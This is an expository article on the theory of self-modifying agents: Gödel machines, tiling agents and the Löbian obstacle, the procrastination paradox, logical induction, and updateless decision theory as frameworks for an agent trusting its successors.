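Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, describe adding a searcher to an existing program as "always harmless". If the searcher takes half the processing time, they argue, a computer twice as fast makes up the loss. But the faster computer could have run the program alone at double speed, so the searcher still halves the program's speed, and only a useful rewrite can make up for that.

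### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, set out to build a Gödel machine, but he and Schmidhuber found the original specification hard to turn into a program. The utility function added up rewards over future time steps, which was awkward to implement. The target theorem compared two values of the switchbit without mentioning switchprog, the program that would rewrite the machine. It was also unclear how the machine's memory should represent the environment, the probabilities and the rewards.

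Their solution uses continuations. A continuation is an explicit record of what a running program will do next. The revised target theorem compares two of them:

```
u(s, { wait until t; run switchprog })

   >  u(s, { run the scheduler as usual })
```

The two researchers also specified that the machine must use its current utility function to evaluate both itself and the proposed rewrite. If it used the rewritten machine's function, a change of goal could be enough to justify the rewrite. They warned programmers that a machine with a badly chosen utility function has an incentive to turn itself into a poor program.

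By 2011 they had built a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to run code that can inspect and change itself, but they described the full Gödel machine as an "ongoing effort". Steunebrink described their progress to Luke Muehlhauser in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). His system, Sleight, gave a running program access to its own code, its variables and the calls it had yet to finish. On an ordinary desktop computer, the program had about 50 million opportunities a second to stop and examine itself. A program could disable itself this way, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

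Steunebrink considered self-inspection solved, but he did not have working proofs to control it. He was still writing the hardware axioms, a formal description of how Sleight runs programs, in a form that a program inside Sleight could reason about. He saw Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle, and he did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle code that was already running, had limited resources and contained the prover itself. He doubted that anyone could start a Gödel machine and just wait for results. He expected AI systems to need regular tests and corrections as they developed, much as children do.

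Nobody has completed a full Gödel machine. Several later systems use the name but drop the requirement for proof. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents testing as a more feasible way to choose changes than proof, and *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a system that estimates an agent's potential from the performance of its descendants. Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems in general have replaced formal guarantees with statistical approximations.

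### What AI theorem provers change

By 2026, AI systems were solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, and they could write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, which let an ordinary program check every step. These advances greatly weaken an early objection to the Gödel machine, that AI systems could not prove difficult theorems without human help.

A prover of this kind could replace the machine's original searcher. Training gives a high probability to the sorts of argument that tend to work, so the delay factor 1/P(w) could fall from something like 10³⁰ to a level that a computer can handle. The prover would not have to be reliable, because the checker would reject any invalid proof. Fallenstein and Soares analyse a similar design, in which a "suggester" proposes an action and a proof that it is at least as good as a safe default. The machine takes the action only if the proof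 is valid, and otherwise falls back on the default.

The benefits should be greatest for changes to ordinary software, where the axioms are nearly complete. For example, to prove that a sorting routine with fewer steps always gives the same results as the old one, the prover needs only the rules of the programming language and a description of the computer. A machine might safely make many such improvements, though most would resemble the gains from an optimizing compiler, which soon run out.

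Faster search also raises the standard that a rewrite must meet. In the lever example, suppose a better prover could find and prove another candidate in 4 seconds instead of 40. If the machine waited, it would earn 2 in those 4 seconds and at most 596 afterwards. The most it could earn by waiting would rise from 580 to 598, so the old proof that switching is worth 590 would no longer be enough to justify ending the search.

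Better provers help much less with supplying axioms about the world. Suppose a language model could switch to new weights that might improve its medical advice. The initial state axioms could list every weight exactly. But proving that the new weights will lead to better advice would also require a formal definition of good advice and assumptions about diseases, patients and the questions people will ask. These assumptions have to come from observation, and some may be wrong. An AI system could draft them, but the proof checker would confirm only that the conclusion follows from them.

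## Tiling agents and the problem of trusting a successor's proofs

The lever machine's rewrite deleted its searcher, so the new version would never rewrite itself again. A machine that keeps improving has to hand control to successors that make further changes based on their own proofs. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a machine that requires proof cannot approve such a successor in the obvious way, even if the successor follows the same rules.

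Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), a tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the design repeats like a tile on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later project description, gives a more general definition, in which a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them, and whose successor also has them, will never modify itself in a way that changes them. In the 2013 model, the properties are the agent's goal and its standard of proof.

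### Trusting an agent without predicting it

A parent that could predict everything its child will do could check each action in advance and would not need to trust the child. The reference article *Vingean reflection* points out that the engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov. But they knew how it searched for moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win.

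Fallenstein and Soares define Vingean reflection as an agent's reasoning about its own future versions, which has to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than the agent is now (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). An agent that could predict those versions in detail would already be as intelligent as they are, so a less intelligent agent has to reason about them abstractly. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued that people could not foresee what greater minds would do.

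Expected utility theory in its usual form ignores this principle. AIXI, for example, decides what it would do in every later situation before it takes its first action. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, contrasts this with agents that can choose an action without planning all the later ones. Any agent with limited computing time has to work that way.

A parent in this position can still prove general statements, such as "every action the child takes will achieve the goal". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether the parent could prove enough of these statements to approve a child.

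### A parent, a child and two registers

In one example, the goal is for two registers, or storage locations, to hold numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. The parent agent reasons in a formal system, T, and takes an action only if T proves that the action will achieve the goal. It can write 2 and 6 in the registers because T can prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12.

Instead of solving the problem itself, the parent could build a child that follows the same rule and also reasons in T. Suppose the parent can already prove that the child will write something. The natural argument for building the child goes like this:

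1. The child writes a pair of numbers only if T proves that the pair meets the goal. The parent can verify this by reading the child's program.
2. So whatever pair the child writes, T proves that it meets the goal.
3. If T proves something, it is true.
4. So whatever pair the child writes meets the goal, and the parent may build the child.

The third step is a soundness principle. The programmers presumably believe it, since they told the parent to act on T's proofs. But the parent can use the principle only if T proves it, and T does not prove it.

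The pair 3 and 5, whose sum is 8 but whose product is 15, shows why. To be sure that the child will not write 3 and 5, the parent has to prove that T contains no proof of 3 × 5 = 12. If T were inconsistent, it would contain such a proof, because anything follows from a contradiction. The parent would therefore have to prove in T that T is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

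This parent can easily avoid the problem in two ways. It could build a child that adds and multiplies the two numbers before writing them, and T can prove that such a child never writes a wrong pair. The parent could also ask the child for a suggestion and check the arithmetic itself. Neither method works for a goal that no quick calculation can check, such as running a power station safely for thirty years. For such a goal, the child would have to rely on general arguments, which the parent would have to approve before the child had found them.

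### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the general result in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", then T already proves φ. So if T cannot prove a statement, it also cannot prove that any proof of that statement in T would be correct.

The proof uses three facts about any formal system that contains enough arithmetic:

- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
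- T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside T.

It also needs a self-referential sentence, ψ, that means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's methods supply one, much as Kleene's theorem gives a program access to its own text. If φ is "3 × 5 = 12", then ψ is "if T proves this sentence, then 3 × 5 = 12".

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

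1. If T proved ψ, it would also prove what ψ means, which is □ψ → φ.
2. It would prove □ψ as well, by the first fact, and from these two statements it would prove φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, using the second and third facts, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so T proves □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is what ψ means, so T proves ψ.
6. By the first fact, T proves □ψ.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves φ.

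If T could prove the soundness principle for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones such as 3 × 5 = 12. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it also affects Gödel machines.

### A chain of ever weaker successors

A parent can trust a child that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be ZFC plus, for each statement, the axiom that if T₀ proves the statement, it is true. Let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₇ can build a child that reasons in T₆, and that child can build one that reasons in T₅. The seventh descendant reasons in T₀ and cannot use this argument to justify building a child. All these systems are consistent under an assumption that set theorists often use to show that ZFC is consistent.

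A designer could raise the limit from seven by starting at T with the subscript 10¹⁰⁰, and no computer would ever reach the end of that count. The count would drop at every step, even when the agent changes nothing, because Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that leaves its code alone as one that rewrites itself into an identical copy.

The chain has other problems. The subscript is unrelated to how well an agent reasons about anything else, since every system in the chain can prove all the theorems of ZFC. Two agents at the same level cannot rely on each other's proofs. A child cannot rely on its parent's proofs either, because the parent reasoned in a stronger system. If the parent leaves a file of its theorems, the child has to prove them again, and may be unable to if the parent used an axiom that the child lacks.

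### The procrastination paradox

One of the two constructions in the 2013 paper is an infinite sequence of systems in which each proves the next one sound. None is weaker than a base system chosen at the start, so the agents can keep building successors forever. The workshop summary calls this construction "Marcello's Waterfall", after Herreshoff. Yudkowsky soon found a serious fault in it, which he described in *The Procrastination Paradox*, one of the short reports from a December 2013 workshop listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

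Fallenstein and Soares explain the paradox with an agent that wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each step, the agent can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so the button never gets pressed.

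Each agent in the sequence has proved that the button will be pressed at some later step, which is false. Yet their systems can be consistent. The statement doesn't specify which step, so the agents can observe an unpressed button a million times without contradicting it.

A simpler example of a consistent system that proves something false is ordinary arithmetic with the added axiom "there is a proof in arithmetic of a contradiction". If arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent too. But the axiom is false, because no such proof exists. An agent that acts on what it proves needs a sound system, meaning one that proves only true statements, and soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency.

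An agent that uses plain ZFC does press the button. It cannot prove that its later self will be right, so it has no proof that waiting will work. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and that anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back.

The paradox depends on an unlimited future and a goal for which speed doesn't matter. If the button had to be pressed by step 100, an agent at step 100 couldn't leave it to a later step, so it would press it. Real tasks usually have deadlines or lose value with delay, so a machine is unlikely to meet the paradox in its pure form. The paradox is more useful for showing a flaw in a line of reasoning than for predicting what machines will do. Reasoning that can justify waiting forever isn't a reliable way to decide which successors to trust.

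Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems that are all sound, but each proves the next one right only about statements that a single counterexample could refute. "The AI never destroys the world" is such a statement if the world follows computable rules, because if it were false, calculating what happens up to the moment of destruction would refute it. A consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove such a statement if it is false, since it could also prove the counterexample. An agent therefore needs only a proof that the next system is consistent to trust it on these statements. "The button will be pressed at some time" is not such a statement, so the argument for waiting fails.

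An agent can use this sequence to pursue rewards as well as to avoid disasters. Fallenstein and Soares give later rewards less and less weight, so the rewards after any step can add only a limited amount to the total. A comparison between two infinite totals then becomes a claim about finite stretches of time, and one counterexample could refute that claim.

An agent built on these sequences still cannot trust a successor that uses its own system, though it can trust one that uses the next system. The workshop summary describes the extreme case as the "AI suicide problem", in which an agent with a strict safety rule wants to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will remain safe. The infinite sequences let it rewrite itself instead, but it has to do so each time it examines its own code.

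### A proof that covers any number of steps

The other construction in the 2013 paper lets every generation use the same system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called it parametric polymorphism, and researchers later renamed it model polymorphism. The system contains a symbol, κ, for a whole number that it does not specify, and it has a weakened soundness principle:

if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

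As a simplified example of how an agent could use this principle, suppose a robot must never start a fire. It takes an action only if it can prove there will be no fire in the next κ minutes. The robot is considering whether to spend one minute building a child robot that follows the same rule.

1. The robot proves that building the child will not cause a fire during that minute.
2. The child will then act only if it has a proof that there will be no fire in the following κ minutes.
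3. By the weakened principle, there will be no fire in the following κ − 1 minutes.
4. With the minute of building, that makes κ minutes without a fire, so the robot may build the child.

The child can approve its own child by the same argument. Because the proof works for every value of κ, it implies that there will never be a fire.

The weakened principle is sound, provided the other axioms are true. When κ is 0, the principle has no content, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. When κ is 1, the principle implies only that those theorems hold for 0, which is correct, so everything the system proves is also true for κ = 1. The same reasoning applies to every larger whole number. The system proves that it is consistent if κ is greater than 0, but it cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so there is no conflict with Gödel's theorem.

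Parametric polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox. To put off pressing a button, a robot would have to prove that the button will be pressed within κ minutes for every value of κ, including κ = 0, which requires pressing it now.

The workshop summary describes a shortcut that the method still cannot justify: imitating an exact copy of oneself. Suppose an agent faces a difficult decision and sees its copy, in the same situation, think for a long time and then act. The agent can prove that its copy acts only on proofs of safety, so it should be able to save time by taking the same action. But it trusts copies of itself only about future decisions, and this one is about the present. A commenter objected that an agent that imitates its copies might do something nobody had checked. The summary's author then added the condition that the copy must have reached the decision by its own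 reasoning.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar developed the method beyond a sketch in a 2015 paper, applying it in HOL, a system for writing and checking formal proofs by computer. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) discusses the paper.

### Acting on sentences that are only assertible

Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) starts with a more modest kind of delegation, in which a machine builds an assistant to look for proofs in the machine's own system. The machine is allowed to act if A is true, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. But the report establishes only that A has a proof, and by Löb's theorem the machine cannot generally infer A from that. It must check the assistant's proof line by line, even though the result is known in advance.

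The same thing can happen to a single machine. The workshop summary describes an agent that runs short of memory and writes a hard-won theorem in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true.

Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for it. From A, the system can conclude that A is assertible, but it has no general principle for the reverse inference. With a few more axioms, the system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver then changes the rule for action instead of the logic, so that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The machine can then act on results reported by its assistant or recorded in its own notebook.

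Adding the missing principle, which would let the system infer any sentence from its assertibility, would make the system inconsistent. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so the system proves that L is false. With the added principle, L could not be assertible, because the system could then infer L, which it has proved false. But that L is not assertible is exactly what L states, so L would also be true. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle for assertibility, so the system cannot assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

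Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the new system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that such a statement is assertible.

Independent successors are harder because the parent has to approve all of a child's future judgements in advance, whereas the machine with the assistant had to accept only one particular result. One of Weaver's two suggestions is to let the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean protecting some parts of its code from change.

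The second uses an endless list of numbers, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each 1 larger than the next. The first agent acts if it can prove that the action will make "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. Its child only has to prove that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over. When the parent reasons about the child's proofs, it adds one layer of assertibility, which brings the total to κ₁, so the parent can approve the child. The child can approve its own successor in the same way, and all the agents use the same formal system.

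Ordinary whole numbers cannot count down for ever, so the condition on which the agents act has no clear meaning. The system is still consistent, because any contradiction would involve only finitely many of the κs, and those could stand for ordinary numbers. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number, but admits that the solution is "nonstandard" and doubts that the problem has a standard one.

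### Logics without introspection

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same obstacle in logics of knowledge and belief, which economists, philosophers and computer scientists use to describe rational agents. Many of these logics include positive introspection, the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. It has the same form as the third fact in the proof of Löb's theorem. The logics also contain counterparts of the first two, so Löb's theorem follows once an agent can consider self-referential sentences.

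In a logic where knowledge is always true, the agent knows that whatever it knows is true, so by Löb's theorem it knows everything, including contradictions. Ahrenbach shows that four widely used or historically important logics fail in this way or a similar one.

Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive introspection, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. In the stronger logic, an agent believes a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim. In the weaker one, the agent needs only some evidence that it knows the claim. These assumptions fit people fairly well.

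They are less useful to an agent that acts on formal proofs. Such an agent can't drop the third fact, because it holds in any formal system with enough arithmetic.

The new logics also face a simpler paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague studied in the early 1960s. It concerns the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know the sentence, and by showing this the logic has proved the sentence itself. But both of Ahrenbach's logics have a rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows the sentence, which is a contradiction. The argument does not use introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences, but allowing this one makes both logics inconsistent. A working version would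 have to restrict either the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves or the principle that whatever the agent knows is true.

### Whether the obstacle matters for real machines

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the Löbian obstacle to stop anyone from building AI. According to the online discussion of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, it is "neither obvious nor certain" that studying the obstacle brings safe AI closer, and people who can build AI might solve the problem while doing something else. The argument for starting with it was that a precise problem, with proofs that either work or fail, is more instructive than intuition alone.

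The most obvious objection is that real systems do not act on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares agree that their assumption is unrealistic, since logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But they argue that logic suits reasoning about source code, and that an AI would probably use some form of it to become very confident about a later version's program. They also expect similar problems in other frameworks, and cite a probabilistic system that has almost the same procrastination paradox.

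Their point about source code is sound but covers less than it may appear to. Engineers already prove that particular programs meet their specifications, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because those programs do not act on proofs of their own. The theorem becomes an obstacle only when the successor will make decisions by proof in a system at least as strong as its parent's.

A designer could keep the proof checker and its axioms fixed, so that the machine can rewrite everything else without having to approve a new reasoner. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* prefers research along these lines, with a fixed "meta level" above an AI that can still become very powerful. People would have to vouch for the axioms, as they already do when they rely on ZFC. But the machine could never improve the fixed part or correct any mistake in it.

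*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* challenges the definition of trust, which requires the parent to prove that the child's conclusions will be true. This does seem too strict. The parent acts on T's theorems without a proof that T is sound, so it is strange to demand one before it lets a child do the same. However, a rule that let the parent build any child that reasons in T and has the same goal would be too permissive. The agent with the button could wait forever, since each later version meets both conditions. The rule needs some restriction to prevent this, and Fallenstein's sequence and the parametric method show what kinds can work.

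None of these theorems applies directly to a trained neural network, because its successors' decisions will come from learned weights and nobody will have a proof that those decisions are right. Vingean reflection is still a problem for such a system, which has to judge a more capable successor without knowing what that successor will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximize expected utility instead of agents that need proofs.

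## Trusting a successor under uncertainty

An agent that maximizes expected utility will build a successor if it expects a better result from doing so than from its other options. It does not need to prove that the successor's decisions will be right. As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, the source of the Löbian obstacle, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's proof relies on the fact that a system that proves both A and "if A, then B" also proves B. High probability is not always preserved in this step. If A and "if A, then B" each have a probability of 90 percent, the probability of B may be only 80 percent.

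It may also be possible to avoid the obstacle without giving up proofs. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor suggests that an agent should prove that there will be safety proofs for its future actions when the time comes, rather than try to prove directly that those actions will be safe. In the example of the two registers, the parent could then stop once it had shown that T proves whatever the child writes to be correct. It would not need to go from proof to truth, a step T cannot justify. Payor describes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions, but he does not consider the idea new and expects it to be brittle.

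### Uncertainty about mathematics

A parent may have its successor's full program and still not know what the program will do, because the parent has not had time to run it. To choose by expected utility, the parent needs probabilities for the results of calculations it has not finished. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls uncertainty about such results logical uncertainty. For example, someone who does not know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even can find out by thinking for longer, without the new observation they would need to learn how a coin landed.

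The standard rules of probability do not allow this kind of doubt. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain about the digit. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would therefore already have to know every consequence of its axioms. I. J. Good noticed this problem in 1950.

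### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. For every sentence in a formal language, an imaginary market offers a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75 percent that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences, and a good reasoner's price for a sentence on its way to being proved should rise long before the proof arrives.

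Traders keep the prices reasonable. A trader is a program that uses each day's prices to choose what to buy and sell. Its running time on day n can grow like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ. A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

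For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and makes 50 cents a day from then on, so this market is not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of A and B is true, but can never prove either one separately. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5 on holdings worth at least $10. If the prices stayed this low, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit.

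Many properties of good reasoning follow from this condition. The price of every sentence eventually settles, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. The market also learns patterns before the prover can confirm them. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far longer on each new input, a logical inductor learns to be nearly certain by day n that the nth output will be 0, 1 or 2, even if computing that output would take a million days. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

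### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such a market. Each day it takes a growing list of traders, gives each one a budget and a weight, and combines them into one large trader. Traders further down the list get smaller weights. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

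Suppose two traders are trading shares in a single sentence. At a price of p dollars, the first wants to buy 10 × (0.9 − p) shares and the second wants to buy 10 × (0.6 − p), where a negative number means selling. If their weights are ½ and ¼, the combined order is 5 × (0.9 − p) + 2.5 × (0.6 − p), which is zero when p is 0.8. At that price, the first trader's weighted order is to buy half a share and the second's is to sell half a share, so the large trader that combines them does nothing.

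Suitable prices always exist because a tiny change in price can cause only a small change in a trader's order. If the large trader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, it must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many sentences at once.

On day n, the algorithm limits the large trader's gain to 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the trader's total gain stays below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and the budgets limit how much the other traders can lose. Since the large trader cannot exploit the market, no trader can.

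The smoothness rule also deals with sentences about the market itself. One example is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". This sentence is true if its price is below 80 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. The algorithm learns to set a price so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it will fall on.

### Trust in later beliefs

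Among the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues prove is a form of self-trust. Roughly,

P_now( φ | P_later(φ) > p ) ≳ p

Here φ is a sentence, P_now and P_later are the reasoner's probabilities today and on some later day, and the vertical bar means "given that". The symbol ≳ means "at least", apart from an error that shrinks towards zero over time.

Suppose φ is the claim that a new control program gives no wrong command on any of a billion test inputs, and the reasoner currently gives φ a probability of 30 percent. It sees a one in four chance that more computation will raise this to 96 percent, and a three in four chance that it will lower it to 8 percent. These average to 30 percent because another theorem makes today's probability match the expected later one. On the assumption that its later probability will be above 95 percent, the reasoner now gives φ a probability of at least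 95 percent, even though it doesn't know what the later reasoning will be.

This is close to what Vingean reflection requires, and to the soundness principle that the proof-based parent could not prove. The reasoner has no proof that its own axioms are consistent, so the probability it assigns to their consistency settles somewhere below 1. But an agent that weighs probabilities can act without certainty.

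The theorem has to allow for one exception. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below 50 percent". If the later probability is 50 percent or more, φ is false, so the reasoner should not trust its later self about φ. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp cutoff at p with a gradual one. A logical inductor gives φ a probability of about 50 percent if it learns only that its later probability will be extremely close to 50 percent, but a very low probability if it learns that the later probability will be exactly 50 percent.

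This kind of self-trust covers later days of the same market, but not a successor that forms its beliefs in some other way. It also has no bearing on whether the successor will have the same goal.

### Guarantees without a deadline

Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run. A market could set absurd prices for its first million days and still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains from a finite run of mistakes. An agent that has to decide this year whether to hand control to a successor might still be in that early period.

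No program can calculate in general how long to wait for a provable sentence's price to get close to $1. Suppose one could name, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so for a small enough margin it would be outside the margin at some point after the named day. Checking for this while searching for a proof would reveal whether any given sentence is provable, and no program can always determine that.

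The algorithm is also very slow, because it finds its prices by trying possible lists of them one after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and intend the algorithm as a standard for practical methods, like Solomonoff induction, rather than for practical use. Unlike Solomonoff induction, logical induction is computable, but it does not choose which questions deserve more thought or make decisions. An agent would also need a decision rule, preferably one it would not want to replace.

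### Decisions the agent would have committed to

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. Many familiar decision rules fail this test even when the second agent is the first agent an hour later.

An agent that updates on what it observes may want to replace its own decision rule, as Vladimir Nesov's problem of counterfactual mugging (2009) shows. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100, or $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on the coin will refuse. Before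 the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays, so its decision rule does not tile.

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes the rewrite unnecessary. The agent asks which response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In the first version, UDT 1.0, the agent's response to an observation o is

π*(o) = the action a that maximizes E[ u | π*(o) = a ]

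where π* is the agent's policy, a rule that gives an action for each observation, and u is its utility. The expected value, E, uses the agent's prior probabilities even though it has now seen o. After heads, the agent still values paying at $45, so it pays.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice. The experimenter erases its memory of the first press, but tells it that it is now choosing for the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent assigns probability q to pressing green the other time, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5 × (1 − q), so it will press red whenever q is below one third. An agent that initially expects to press red can therefore do so both times and get $5 instead of $10.

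Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. It compares green–green, red–red and the two mixed policies, and picks green–green.

### Two short tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues first prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. A world where programs received less utility for being written in a particular language would be unfair.

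One robot solders its own circuits so that it will press a green button tomorrow. A second robot only pretends to solder, with movements that look the same, and presses the button tomorrow anyway. The two policies lead to the same behaviour, so in a fair world they have the same utility. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves the same but leaves the agent's program unchanged. UDT 1.1 considers every policy, including these counterparts, so a self-modifying policy can never have strictly higher utility than all the alternatives.

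The fairness assumption excludes speed, one of the main reasons a real machine would have for rewriting itself. Under the theorem, a new program that makes the same choices in half the time is no improvement. The theorem also does not rule out an agent modifying itself out of indifference. Demski and colleagues object that the agent does not really trust anyone, because it works out its whole policy in one calculation, which ignores the Vingean principle.

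The second theorem covers UDT 1.0, which makes one decision at a time, and it needs a further assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then for every observation the agent must judge that policy's action to be at least as good as its own. The red-button agent violates this because it judges green to be worse even though green–green is the better policy.

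The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one.
2. The agent's policy has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. By fairness, the two are equally good.
3. By Policy Coordination, the agent must judge the counterpart's action after that observation to be at least as good as its own.
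4. But the counterpart's action is an ordinary one, which contradicts the first step.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this either, because the agent's trust comes almost directly from what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", namely that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

### A later choice that the agent cannot predict

In the third theorem, the agent knows how it will make a later decision but not what it will decide. Suppose it acts once today and once tomorrow, and could rewire itself today to force a particular action tomorrow. Each self-modification can fix only one other response and can't force further self-modifications. It also always works as intended. The argument against rewiring has five steps:

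1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire today and taking the forced action tomorrow anyway. This is another fairness assumption.
2. That combination can't be worth more than the best pair of actions for today and tomorrow in which today's action is an ordinary one.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that best pair if it acts suitably today and leaves tomorrow's action to a calculation whose answer it does not yet know. The calculation would identify the best pair and take tomorrow's action from it.
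4. The agent is sure that this calculation would select the same action for tomorrow as its usual rule, which considers tomorrow's decision separately.
5. The agent already knows that it will follow its usual rule tomorrow, so assuming this adds no information. Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action today.

The third step is an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value. It could fail if the agent doesn't know what it will later choose. Suppose that, for tomorrow, the agent values action A at 6 and action B at 5, but thinks its later calculation is equally likely to select either. If it expects to learn nothing new about A and B, it values leaving the decision open at only 5.5, so it would rather rewire itself to take A.

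The theorem rules this out by requiring the agent to know how good its later choice will be, or to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The third theorem is still better than the second, because the agent reasons about its own decision rule, but much of the conclusion is built into the assumptions.

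The proof also requires the agent to have accurate expectations about its own expectations. An existing framework allows this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out.

### An updateless agent with bad early beliefs

Demski and colleagues hope to replace these assumptions with a version of logical induction. One obstacle is that UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which in a logical inductor can be almost anything. An agent that always did what it would have wanted on day 1 would be acting on beliefs it had formed with very little thought.

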